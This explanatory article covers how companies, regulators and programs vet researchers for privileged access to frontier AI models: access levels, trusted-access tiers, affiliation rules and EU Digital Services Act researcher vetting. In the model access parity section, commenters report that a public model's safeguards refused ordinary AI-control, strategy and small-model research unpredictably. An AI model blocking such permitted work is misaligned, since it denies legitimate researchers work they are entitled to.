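# Vetting and credentialing researchers for privileged access to AI models

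## Privileged access and the bodies that grant it

Anyone with an account can use the public version of a commercial AI model on much the same terms. Refusal training, automated filters and monitoring stop the model from helping any of these users with dangerous requests. Privileged access means access to a model, to its internals or to subsidized use of it on terms the general public does not get. A company may let some researchers test a model before its release, turn off some of the safeguards for them, or show them what happens inside the network as it computes. Often it just gives them free use.

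The access-granting body, which may be a company, a public agency, a regulator or a panel, decides who gets privileged access. It checks each applicant before granting access and sometimes afterwards, and these checks are called vetting. Vetting matters most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because their abilities serve both good and bad purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in hospital software is equally useful for repairing the software and for holding the hospital to ransom.

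### What there is to grant

Credits, which are prepaid use of a model or a cloud service, are a common grant. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) found ten routes with public terms and open or recurring applications through which academics could get frontier AI, or the computing power for it, on September 19, 2026. Six gave credits, two gave seats (user accounts on a paid plan), one gave computing time, and one gave a mixture. The sums can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offers $10 million for defensive security work, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million for open-source security. Credits usually buy the ordinary public model, so they reduce a researcher's costs without changing the model's safeguards.

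Other grants change what a researcher can do with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort these grants into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They wrote for outside evaluators, who test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but the levels fit other researchers well enough.

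AL1 is black-box access, which means the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internals. It includes much that the public rarely sees: checkpoints (snapshots of the model from various points in training), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), the ability to turn filters on or off, and a "helpful-only" variant that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had roughly this access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post about the results.

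AL2, or grey-box access, adds fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses. It also adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. These save a lot of work. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only prompt the model and read its answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can instead calculate the answer's probability by adding up the figures for its successive words.

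AL3 is white-box access. The evaluator can see activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change the result. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model toward any objective that can be written as a formula. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model. One reason for developers to hesitate is that an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone, and with activations and gradients might recover parts of the model itself. Running the tests on the developer's own servers, so that the model's parameters never leave them, reduces that risk. The access levels also assume that evaluators get at least 20 business days, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week.

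The scale ranks how far an outsider can see into a model, not how much harm the outsider could do. A helpful-only model sits at AL1, the shallowest level, yet Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator using one for a cyberattack. Gradients sit at AL3, but access to them mainly endangers the developer's own property. Removing refusals can make a very large difference to what a user gets. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in an internal test of advanced cybersecurity requests, the general model completed 1.5% and a version for approved users completed 95.0%.

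In November 2026 OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement that the three levels do not quite cover. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to study models during training and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, has a six-week on-site pilot to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

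### Who decides

AI companies mostly decide who gets privileged access to their models. The clearest current example is in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model that only vetted organizations can use. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work, so Anthropic is mainly deciding which users to trust with fewer restrictions. This is a trusted access program, which gives verified users a more capable or less restricted model than the public version. The company can usually also revoke access. For that reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources that AI testing needs, counts a philanthropic grant as the researcher's own for its term, but company credits as only partly so.

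Governments have also begun to decide who gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the US government a preview of certain models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for which models count is classified. Later that month, with government approval, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It had withdrawn the model after a US export directive.

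The European Union's AI Office is a regulator and works from published law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can request documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, or bring in independent experts to do so. RUSI considers the contrast between published law and classified thresholds central, and it matters to researchers because they can read only the former. Access is difficult by either route, and RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator.

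Public computing programs, such as the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, provide computing time. Universities can act as intermediaries, as the University of Toronto does when it awards credits for Claude. A researcher's employer may also require approval, which no program's terms mention. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research team and then asked the information technology office whether the team could use it, as university policy required. The system opened a ticket, but the office had not given a substantive reply when the study's observation window closed eighteen days later.

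### Why sort users at all

Safeguards on a public model screen requests, but a request often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could be the first step in fixing the code or attacking it. A developer who can see only the request has to answer everyone or no one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 paper on building models with separable abilities, describes this as an all-or-nothing choice. A developer can avoid this choice by also considering who is asking.

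The fullest version of this reasoning is "differential access", which means shaping access to AI with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the term to a report they helped write in 2025. The framework offers developers three approaches, from loose to strict.

- **Promote access** suits modest abilities. The developer releases the model widely, perhaps with its weights (the trained numbers that make it up), and may pay or coach important defenders to adopt it. Oversight is thin, so some misuse will slip through.
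- **Manage access** suits the middle range. Major software suppliers might get a model with minimal safeguards, smaller security firms and individual researchers a partly restricted one, and everyone else the baseline. This takes a lot of administration and can slow honest users down.
- **Deny by default** is for abilities on the level of a nation-state's hackers. A select few get in, or the developer runs the model on their behalf. The danger is that attackers steal or build something equivalent while most defenders have nothing to match it.

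To choose among them, a developer first grades the model on a scale from 0, no cybersecurity skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest grade in any area counts, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another ranks as a 5. The developer then grades users by how securely they can handle the tool and how much the rest of society depends on them. Users need higher scores to access more capable models. A talented researcher working alone scores low on both criteria, however good their work, because they have no security department and run no essential service such as a power grid. According to the framework itself, strict schemes exclude skilled people who lack institutional backing.

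Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge other drawbacks. Restriction delays useful products, makes a company's claims about its model harder to verify, and divides the field into those with access and those without. Its protection is also temporary. They estimate that the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by about eight months, after which attackers have the ability anyway, so the benefit depends on what defenders get done in the interval. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, consider the company programs too limited in scope and want a federal one. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what a person denied access can do about it. The framework offers little on that last point because it is a guide for developers.

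The argument applies fairly directly to biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological questions a model should refuse, recommends giving some of the material only to verified scientists under institutional oversight. Access can also be restricted too widely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns against using worry about frontier systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk.

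AI companies moved quickly toward privileged access in 2026, though the idea was older. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Bucknall and Trager had proposed in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* that outside researchers get the minimum access their work required. But until 2026, paying customers could generally use a company's newest model. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated high-capability for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), and started a trusted access pilot with it. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos model to the partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI required approval to use a cybersecurity model and a life-sciences model, according to R&D World. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general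 release. By June the labs were converging on what Axios called "selective access" in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### One application, step by step

Inês Duarte, an invented applicant, is a Brazilian computer scientist at a university in Lisbon. She wants a model without its cybersecurity filters so that she can look for flaws in hospital infusion pump software. The order of the vetting steps varies, and many programs skip some of them.

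The first test is eligibility, which is whether she is the kind of applicant the program is for. Nine of the ten programs in Lavinda's study stated at least one such condition. Her university in Lisbon would satisfy an affiliation requirement, a rule that applicants must belong to a recognized institution. If she had left the university last month, she would be an independent researcher and might be ineligible.

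Next somebody reads her proposal and asks whether the pumps are worth studying, whether she has permission to test them, and whether she needs the filters off. An identity check, usually with documents and a live image, then confirms that she is Inês Duarte. A security check covers how she will protect the account. Her nationality may matter separately from where she works, because a government can restrict a technology by citizenship. The conflict check shows that she advises a start-up that trains its own models, and the developer may worry about what she could pass on.

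She meets all of these requirements, but so do forty other applicants, and there are only ten places. The final selection is a matter of judgment, and if she is rejected, she may never learn why. Aspen Digital observes that when decisions are opaque, organizations shut out of advanced models have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships.

If she gets access, the vetting continues. Anthropic, for instance, keeps users' prompts to its Mythos models and the models' responses for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The body that granted her access could revoke it because of something odd in her records, a change of employer, or a change in the law. She might also struggle to plan around an end date, because six of Lavinda's ten programs did not state how long access lasts.

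### False acceptance and false rejection

At each of these steps, the body can grant access to someone who will misuse it (false acceptance) or refuse someone who would have used it legitimately (false rejection). A stricter check reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and because most applicants are presumably honest, most of the people it rejects can be honest too. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 10 of whom would misuse the access, and a check catches 8 of those 10 but also turns away one in ten honest applicants. It rejects 107 people, 99 of them honest, and still admits two who would misuse the access.

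That may still be the right policy. Let *p* be the chance an applicant will misuse access, *H* the harm if that happens, and *B* the good an honest user would do. Refusal is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the cutoff is about one in a thousand. A reviewer probably can't tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-five-hundred risk by reading an application, so a body that takes the harm seriously will refuse many honest people.

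The body suffers only part of the harm from either mistake. When it wrongly accepts someone, the victims of the attack suffer most, though the developer may lose trade secrets and will probably lose some reputation. When it wrongly rejects Duarte, she loses her project and the hospitals keep their faulty pumps, and hardly anyone hears of it. Blocked requests do similar harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. One would expect this imbalance to make companies too cautious, but approved users are also paying customers, which gives companies a reason to approve more people. It is not obvious which incentive is stronger.

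Privileged access can lead to harm even when the applicant is honest. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access, and two of them, accidental exposure and stolen credentials, can happen to honest researchers. Checks on identity and motive do little about either, so the body granting access also has to assess how well applicants can protect what they are given.

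## Affiliation requirements and independent researchers

An affiliation requirement lets an access-granting body rely on an institution for part of the vetting. A university has already checked its professors' qualifications and can discipline them for misconduct, so a company that admits only university researchers gets some assurance without doing the work itself. An independent researcher has no such backing. Five of the ten programs that Lavinda studied have a hard institution filter, which excludes anyone without the right kind of affiliation, however good their proposal.

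### What an affiliation stands in for

An affiliation is supposed to show that a researcher is competent and to provide an employer who can hold them to account, an ethics board, and a contract partner that the AI company can sue. It is fairly reliable for showing competence, less reliable for accountability, and unreliable for ethics review and contracts.

A principal investigator, the scientist who runs a lab, has usually passed several rounds of hiring and peer review. A university email address is much weaker evidence, since first-year students have one too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which gives academics free accounts, requires applicants to hold a post and to have published in their field within the past three years. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, used to let first-time authors submit if they had an institutional email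 address. It stopped in January 2026 because of a rise in fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

Affiliation provides some accountability because an employer can investigate and punish misuse. But a program's public terms may not say who is liable if, for example, a professor adds a student to a lab's account and the student misuses it. Lavinda had two separate readings made of each program's terms. One found nothing on liability in five of the ten programs, and the other found nothing in seven.

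Ethics boards in the United States are of limited help because they mainly review research on human subjects. A study of whether a model can find flaws in pump software, for example, has no human subjects. Anthropic runs its own biosecurity assessment on applications to AI for Science, its program of credits for research projects, rather than relying on universities to screen for dangerous biology.

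Under the same program, an applicant with an employer must promise Anthropic that the employer has consented, but the employer signs nothing, and the agreement is only between Anthropic and the applicant. A university has a direct role in the contract only when it arranges access itself. OpenAI offers this as an alternative to individual sign-up. The institution uses an order form and then assigns the accounts.

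### What the programs require

Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) gives a lab between 1 and 25 free or discounted accounts for a year. Applicants must be principal investigators or equivalent at an accredited university or a nonprofit research institute. Anthropic excludes for-profit companies, contract research organizations and industry labs. OpenAI's free accounts go to research faculty and postdoctoral researchers, who each get one for themselves and up to two for academic collaborators. Both companies require a minimum rank as well as an affiliation, so doctoral students cannot apply to either program, though a supervisor can add them.

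The rule is more likely meant to stop companies that would otherwise pay full price from claiming the discount than to prevent misuse, because these accounts run the ordinary public product at a lower price. The University of Maryland's staff guide, *Claude Team for Scientists*, advises that a research center with corporate sponsors can still qualify, because eligibility depends on the institution's status, not its source of funding. An unpaid researcher working on AI safety at home does not qualify.

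AI for Science looks more open. When Anthropic expanded the program in August 2026, offering up to $50,000 in credits per project, it announced that "Any researcher is eligible to apply," and the official rules let individuals apply. However, a help page from before the expansion reserved the credits for researchers "attached to research institutions", and Anthropic counted that attachment as part of an application's scientific merit. If reviewers still do so, independent researchers are eligible but at a disadvantage. The credits can also be used only for Anthropic's standard models.

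OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is smaller, offering up to $1,000 in credits for work on the risks and social effects of AI. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to nonprofits that do research and people with an active affiliation to an academic institution or other research organization. OpenAI also checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine, to prevent fraud. It is "especially interested" in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but the affiliation requirement excludes people who have no institution.

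Changing institutions can also interrupt access. OpenAI ties the credits to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university must apply again. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and takes another four to six weeks to issue credits, so a researcher who just misses a review could wait about four months. Adan and colleagues found that none of the company programs in their study offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers who need continued access have to reapply and may be between jobs when they do.

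In cybersecurity, a researcher's affiliation can determine which tasks a model will help with. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes safeguards for approved security professionals in three tiers. Individuals, including people who look for flaws in return for rewards and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access. It covers analyzing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real, and it includes Claude Mythos 5.2, although Mythos is generally reserved for vetted organizations. Authorized attacks to test a system's defenses and the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) require a higher tier.

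Under the cap, applicants with the same evidence can be eligible for different tiers. A testing firm can support its application for the middle tier, Red Team Access, with a recent credit in its own name for a flaw in the CVE list, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities, but a freelancer with the same credit can't apply for that tier. Registering a company would not be enough to qualify the freelancer, because a small firm without such a credit or an equivalent must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, and even a firm with the credit must meet the tier's security requirements.

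A plausible reason for the cap is that the higher tiers require background checks, company accounts and devices that the organization controls, all of which presuppose an employer. Some individuals could probably meet the substance of these requirements, for example by keeping a separate laptop for the work and paying for a background check. Anthropic doesn't yet have a way for them to show this, though it describes the limit as applying "at this time".

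### The authorization gap

A researcher who meets an affiliation requirement through an institution may then need that institution's permission to use the access in research. Lavinda calls the difference between being granted access and being authorized to use it in research the "authorization gap".

The study started with 15 access programs. It excluded two general cloud-credit programs because their pages did not mention AI, and three others because their deadlines had passed. Four of the remaining ten belonged to Anthropic and two to OpenAI. Lavinda used AI models to help code each program on ten questions, in two isolated passes over the same saved documents.

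Lavinda had expected to find many hidden prerequisites, meaning steps that a program's procedure required but its eligibility criteria left out, and that a researcher could not complete alone. Each of the two passes found only three in total, so the hypothesis failed. The programs were fairly clear about who could apply but much vaguer about what happened afterwards.

The passes agreed more on some things than on others. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

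| Measure | One pass | Other pass | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a hard institution filter | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Hidden prerequisites, all programs | 3 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Programs that do not state who is liable | 5 or 7 | 7 or 5 | 0.36 |
| Programs with no clear path from award to use | 8 or 9 | 9 or 8 | 0.28 |
| Eligibility conditions, all programs | 54 or 37 | 37 or 54 | 0.23 |

The count of institution filters is therefore reliable, at least as a reading of the documents. The count of eligibility conditions is less reliable, mainly because a long application form could be counted as one condition in one pass and several in the other. The "no clear path" category is also loose because it combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Finally, both passes were done by AI models and may share a mistake, which even perfect agreement between them would not reveal.

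The second half of the study follows 18 days of Lavinda's unanswered request for a 25-seat workspace. Lavinda limited the work to public or unrestricted data and asked what approval it needed. Under the university's policy, which covered even free AI products, vendor management would pass requests on for validation, but the policy included no decision criteria, deadline or avenue for appeal. The university still hadn't replied when the paper came out. Anthropic could count the seats as awarded and the university could count the request as received, but the students weren't authorized to use the seats.

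This also explains why the search for hidden prerequisites found so few. It covered the programs' documents, but the obstacle was in the university's policy. An independent researcher with a grant of credits would have avoided this delay because they would not have had to ask a university's information technology office.

One case shows that the gap can occur, but not how often it does. Lavinda was both the author and the applicant, and is the only source for the date of the request. Also, 18 days is a short time for a university to consider a new supplier. Maryland's experience may be different. Its guide gives staff an address to write to before they apply, explains which data they can put into Claude, and describes how a lab's workspace fits with the engineering school's existing plan.

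The sample of ten programs also has limits. If it were a random draw from a large population, the true share with an institution filter could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. It was not random, since most of the programs are American and six come from two companies. The study also required public terms, which excluded anything behind a non-disclosure agreement, and outsiders often get unreleased models under such agreements. It therefore describes credits and low-cost seats much better than the most privileged access. Lavinda proposes that programs publish how many awards lead to actual use, how long that takes, whether the institution has approved the work, whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days, and who is accountable for it. This information would show whether the gap is common.

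### Model access parity

For AI safety researchers, the affiliation that matters most may be a job at the AI company itself. Cleo Nardo makes this argument in *Model access for third-parties*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in July 2026. The post defines the "model access gap" as the difference between what company employees can use and what outsiders can, and "model access parity" as a small gap. The outsiders are safety researchers, auditors, forecasters, academics and others trying to make AI go well, and most of them belong to an institution. Nardo does not count the general public or rival AI companies as outsiders.

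The argument mainly concerns AI as a source of labor. Nardo expects outside groups to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labor, and how much work they get for it will depend on which models they can use. Nardo estimates that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. If AI's usefulness grew at a constant exponential rate, a three-month delay would always put outsiders behind by the same factor. Nardo expects the growth rate to rise, so the same delay would put them behind by a larger factor each year.

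Nardo illustrates this with figures based on a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast, so insiders have a 1.4-fold advantage. By February 2029, the two models make it 84 and 9 times as fast, and the advantage is more than ninefold. Nardo cautions that this probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The conclusion also depends heavily on the forecast, since with slower acceleration a few months' delay would be inconvenient rather than disastrous.

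Nardo lists five causes of the gap in model access between a company's staff and outsiders, starting with the most serious. A company may never release its best model, or may release it long after its own staff begin using it. It may add safeguards that do not apply to staff. High prices or usage limits may stop outsiders from running the model on the same scale as staff. Finally, staff can fine-tune a model for their own tasks when outsiders can't.

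Commenters disputed the order. One doubted that companies could keep their revenue growing without selling their best models. Nardo replied that an end to wide release was only plausible, with perhaps a 10% chance. Anthropic has since put Claude Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, on general sale. In that case, safeguards therefore account for more of the gap than non-release does.

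Nardo had seen no outside safety researchers complain about safeguards and so expected them to matter little, but several then complained in the comments. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had been a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who worked on strategy at the research group Forethought, said the first public Fable model blocked the work reasonably often, even though the work was mostly reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. A third gave up on using Fable for experiments with small models after it refused ordinary requests, but someone else had used about two million tokens (word fragments) on similar experiments without a single block. These anecdotes from the model's first weeks are better evidence that the blocks were unpredictable than that they were frequent.

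A bigger problem for these researchers was that they had nowhere to apply. Security professionals could ask OpenAI or Anthropic to relax the cybersecurity safeguards, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for the safeguards on AI research. A commenter from Apollo Research confirmed that Apollo did not have access to Fable without those safeguards. METR had received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards in order to evaluate it, but Nardo pointed out that permission to study a model is different from permission to use it for one's own research. Another commenter thought access for study mattered about as much and required different things, such as the ability to fine-tune the model and see its internals.

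Outside groups also have trouble knowing how to become eligible. One reader asked whether to invest in a security certification. Nardo would once have guessed that security was the main obstacle, but Project Glasswing chose its partners for the importance of their software, so even excellent security would not have got a safety group in. Nardo thought the obstacle had soon changed to something like US citizenship.

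### The case for affiliation rules

An affiliation requirement is quick to apply, because checking an email domain takes seconds. In 2025 Anthropic was receiving thousands of applications a month for free credits for AI safety research, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. If it received 3,000 a month, individual review at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees.

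Requiring an affiliation also makes fraud harder, because a fake applicant is easier to invent than an accredited university. An institution still has records and a reputation to protect after a researcher leaves, whereas a banned individual may return under another name. An employer can also provide protections that a program needs, such as managed devices and someone to contact about unusual account activity.

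It is harder to establish whether affiliated researchers misuse access less often than independent ones. A comparison would need records of misuse in both groups, and seven of Lavinda's ten programs reported no measure of use or outcome. For now, the advantages of affiliation are good reasons to count it in an applicant's favor, but weaker reasons to refuse someone who can provide the same assurance in another way.

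### Substitutes for an institution

Sponsorship already happens inside the seat programs. Anthropic verifies the principal investigator and lets that person add the rest of the lab. It can end the discount or suspend the account if the investigator adds ineligible people to get more discounted seats. But added members must belong to the lab, and OpenAI's collaborators need an academic email, so sponsorship mostly helps junior researchers who already have an affiliation. A broader version would let an established researcher vouch for an independent one and share the consequences of any misuse. This is meant to make sponsors choose carefully, but it would probably also lead them to turn down researchers they don't know.

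A reference requires less of the person who gives it. Under arXiv's new rule, first-time authors need an endorsement from an established author in the same field, but people who have already posted in that section do not. An independent researcher can get in this way with good contacts, but may be stuck without them. An *Open Letter* (2026) describes one independent researcher's challenge to the rule. The researcher requested a disability accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but the difficulty is easy to believe. arXiv also still considers affiliation in mathematics, where authors get automatic endorsement only if they have both an earlier paper and an institutional email, according to *Math Endorsement*.

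A published track record doesn't depend on whom the applicant knows. In 2024 Anthropic asked people who wanted access for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for links to their most relevant past work. They were also asked for any profiles they had on GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Google Scholar, which lists academic papers. A reviewer can check this evidence without calling anyone. But it doesn't help beginners, and good past work is better evidence of skill than of honesty or computer security.

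Beginners can instead get a temporary affiliation through a fellowship. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and that over 65% of them have published work from it. For its cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered four months of funding and mentorship to promising applicants "regardless of previous experience". But fellows work on Anthropic's research priorities, so the program suits people who share those priorities better than people who want to investigate the company. Fellows also mainly use open models and the public versions of commercial ones, so even a fellowship at an AI company may not provide much privileged access.

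## Civil-society organizations and journalists as applicants

Journalists and civil-society organizations (nonprofits that research, monitor or campaign in the public interest) often want to investigate the company whose model or data they need. When that company also decides who gets access, they have to ask the subject of their investigation for permission. Rules written for universities also fit them badly. A reporter may need results within days and can't name the source of a leaked document to a reviewer. A small nonprofit may have no ethics board and no computer system secure enough for sensitive data.

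The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most detailed law on vetting researchers. It covers access to online services' data, not to AI models. Under Article 40, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections. Its drafters had to decide who counts as a researcher and who judges applications. AI companies mostly make these decisions themselves.

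### Who applies to whom

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as what individual users saw or the results of a platform's internal tests. A national regulator decides on applications for this data, and approved applicants become "vetted researchers". Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, and researchers request it directly from the company.

Researchers who want non-public data apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their institution's country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country always makes the decision. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If the regulator approves an application, it sends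 the platform a "reasoned request" to provide specified data by a set date. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

The company under investigation can therefore dispute the data but can't choose the researcher, though it does have some procedural advantages. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights nonprofit, objected to a draft that let only the platform start mediation and let researchers take part only if the regulator invited them. The final rules kept both provisions, although mediation does not bind the regulator.

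### The seven conditions

Article 40(8) sets seven conditions for access to non-public data, and every person named on an application must meet them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which took effect on October 29, 2025, added the procedure and described the evidence regulators should look for.

An applicant must first belong to a research organization. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive defines one as a university, research institute or other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. The body must also be nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. *DSA Recital 97* adds that civil-society organizations may count if they are "conducting scientific research with the primary goal of supporting their public interest mission". A nonprofit could therefore qualify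 if it systematically measures which videos a platform recommends to teenagers, but not if it only campaigns on the issue.

Neither the recital nor the delegated regulation defines scientific research, so the boundary is vague. CDT Europe warned that this vagueness, the data protection rules, and the short or informal contracts common at nonprofits could together largely exclude civil society in practice. The final regulation accepts an employment contract or another legal association as proof of affiliation, which probably covers a formal fellowship. It doesn't let a nonprofit that fails the definition qualify by working with a university.

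Journalists usually cannot become vetted researchers under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) because they are not affiliated with a research organization. A newspaper's primary goal is to publish news, and a freelancer has no organization to name. The regulator Coimisiún na Meán states in *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, that anyone can apply but only people affiliated with a research organization can become vetted researchers. A reporter would need a separate legal tie to one, such as a university research post.

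The second condition is independence from commercial interests. Applicants must declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclosing one is not enough. Most nonprofits should be able to meet this condition, but a commercial newspaper might have more trouble because it competes with the platforms for advertising.

Applicants must also disclose who funds the project, how much they give and for how long. This could deter a nonprofit whose donors want to stay anonymous. However, the public summary of an approved request covers the topic, the platform, the data and the terms of access, so the regulator doesn't have to publish the donors' names.

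The data security condition is probably the hardest for small organizations. They have to identify the risks and describe their safeguards, such as encryption, staff training and plans for deleting the data. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what each user does. Even among the 116 researchers in Coimisiún na Meán's survey, 82% of whom worked at universities and 12% at nonprofits, only 39% had access to such a system, whereas 85% had access to an ethics committee and 74% to legal services. The regulator didn't publish separate figures for nonprofits.

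Applicants must also show that their request is necessary and proportionate by justifying the data and time period and explaining why they can't use any other available source. This suits a researcher with a hypothesis better than a reporter who doesn't yet know what the records contain. The research must study systemic risks in the EU or what the platform does about them, which is a broad scope but excludes, for example, an investigation of the company's taxes. Applicants must also commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time. Nonprofits commonly do this already, but a newspaper with a paywall would have to publish the findings outside it.

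Even a journalist who met all seven conditions would find the procedure awkward. The regulator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. When it approves a request, it publishes the summary, so the subject of the investigation and rival newspapers can see what the reporter is investigating. Coimisiún na Meán also forbids vetted researchers from sharing the data with reviewers or with researchers outside the application, so a reporter presumably couldn't show it to an editor, a fact-checker or the newspaper's lawyer. If the data suggested a different story, the reporter would have to apply again.

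### The public-data route

Article 40(12) drops the affiliation requirement and the commitment to publish. Researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need. They can use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission confirmed in a decision against the social network X that the affiliation rule applies only to non-public data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. AlgorithmWatch's *Accessing Public Data from Online Platforms & Search Engines* (2025), a guide for members of nonprofits, lists journalists among the people who can use this route.

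The table applies the two sets of conditions to typical applicants. The law doesn't mention journalists, so the entries for them are an interpretation of its general terms.

| Applicant | Non-public data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that does scientific research for its mission | Eligible | Eligible |
| Nonprofit that only campaigns | Ineligible | Eligible for a project that is itself research on a systemic risk |
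| Journalist at a nonprofit newsroom | Normally ineligible without a tie to a research organization | Eligible for such a project |
| Journalist at a commercial newspaper | Ineligible without such a tie | Uncertain, because of the independence condition |
| Freelance journalist | Ineligible without such a tie | Eligible for such a project if free of commercial interests |

The weakness of this route is that the company decides who gets access. X approved nobody before January 26, 2024, and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May of that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although the law allows them to apply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers, according to *What X's Corrected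 Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X has since agreed to change its screening, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026.

X may be an extreme case, but researchers have had trouble getting data from other platforms too. Of the 27 people in Coimisiún na Meán's survey who had used a platform's own access program, two received all the data they requested, 16 received part and nine received none. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

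### Results of the vetted route

A regulator has less reason than a platform to turn critics away, but the vetted route has so far produced even less access. Before the route opened, 103 researchers in the Irish survey expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the opening, regulators had received 49 applications in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The shortfall is large, even though respondents had recruited one another through research networks, so were probably keener than most, and people tend to do less than they say they will.

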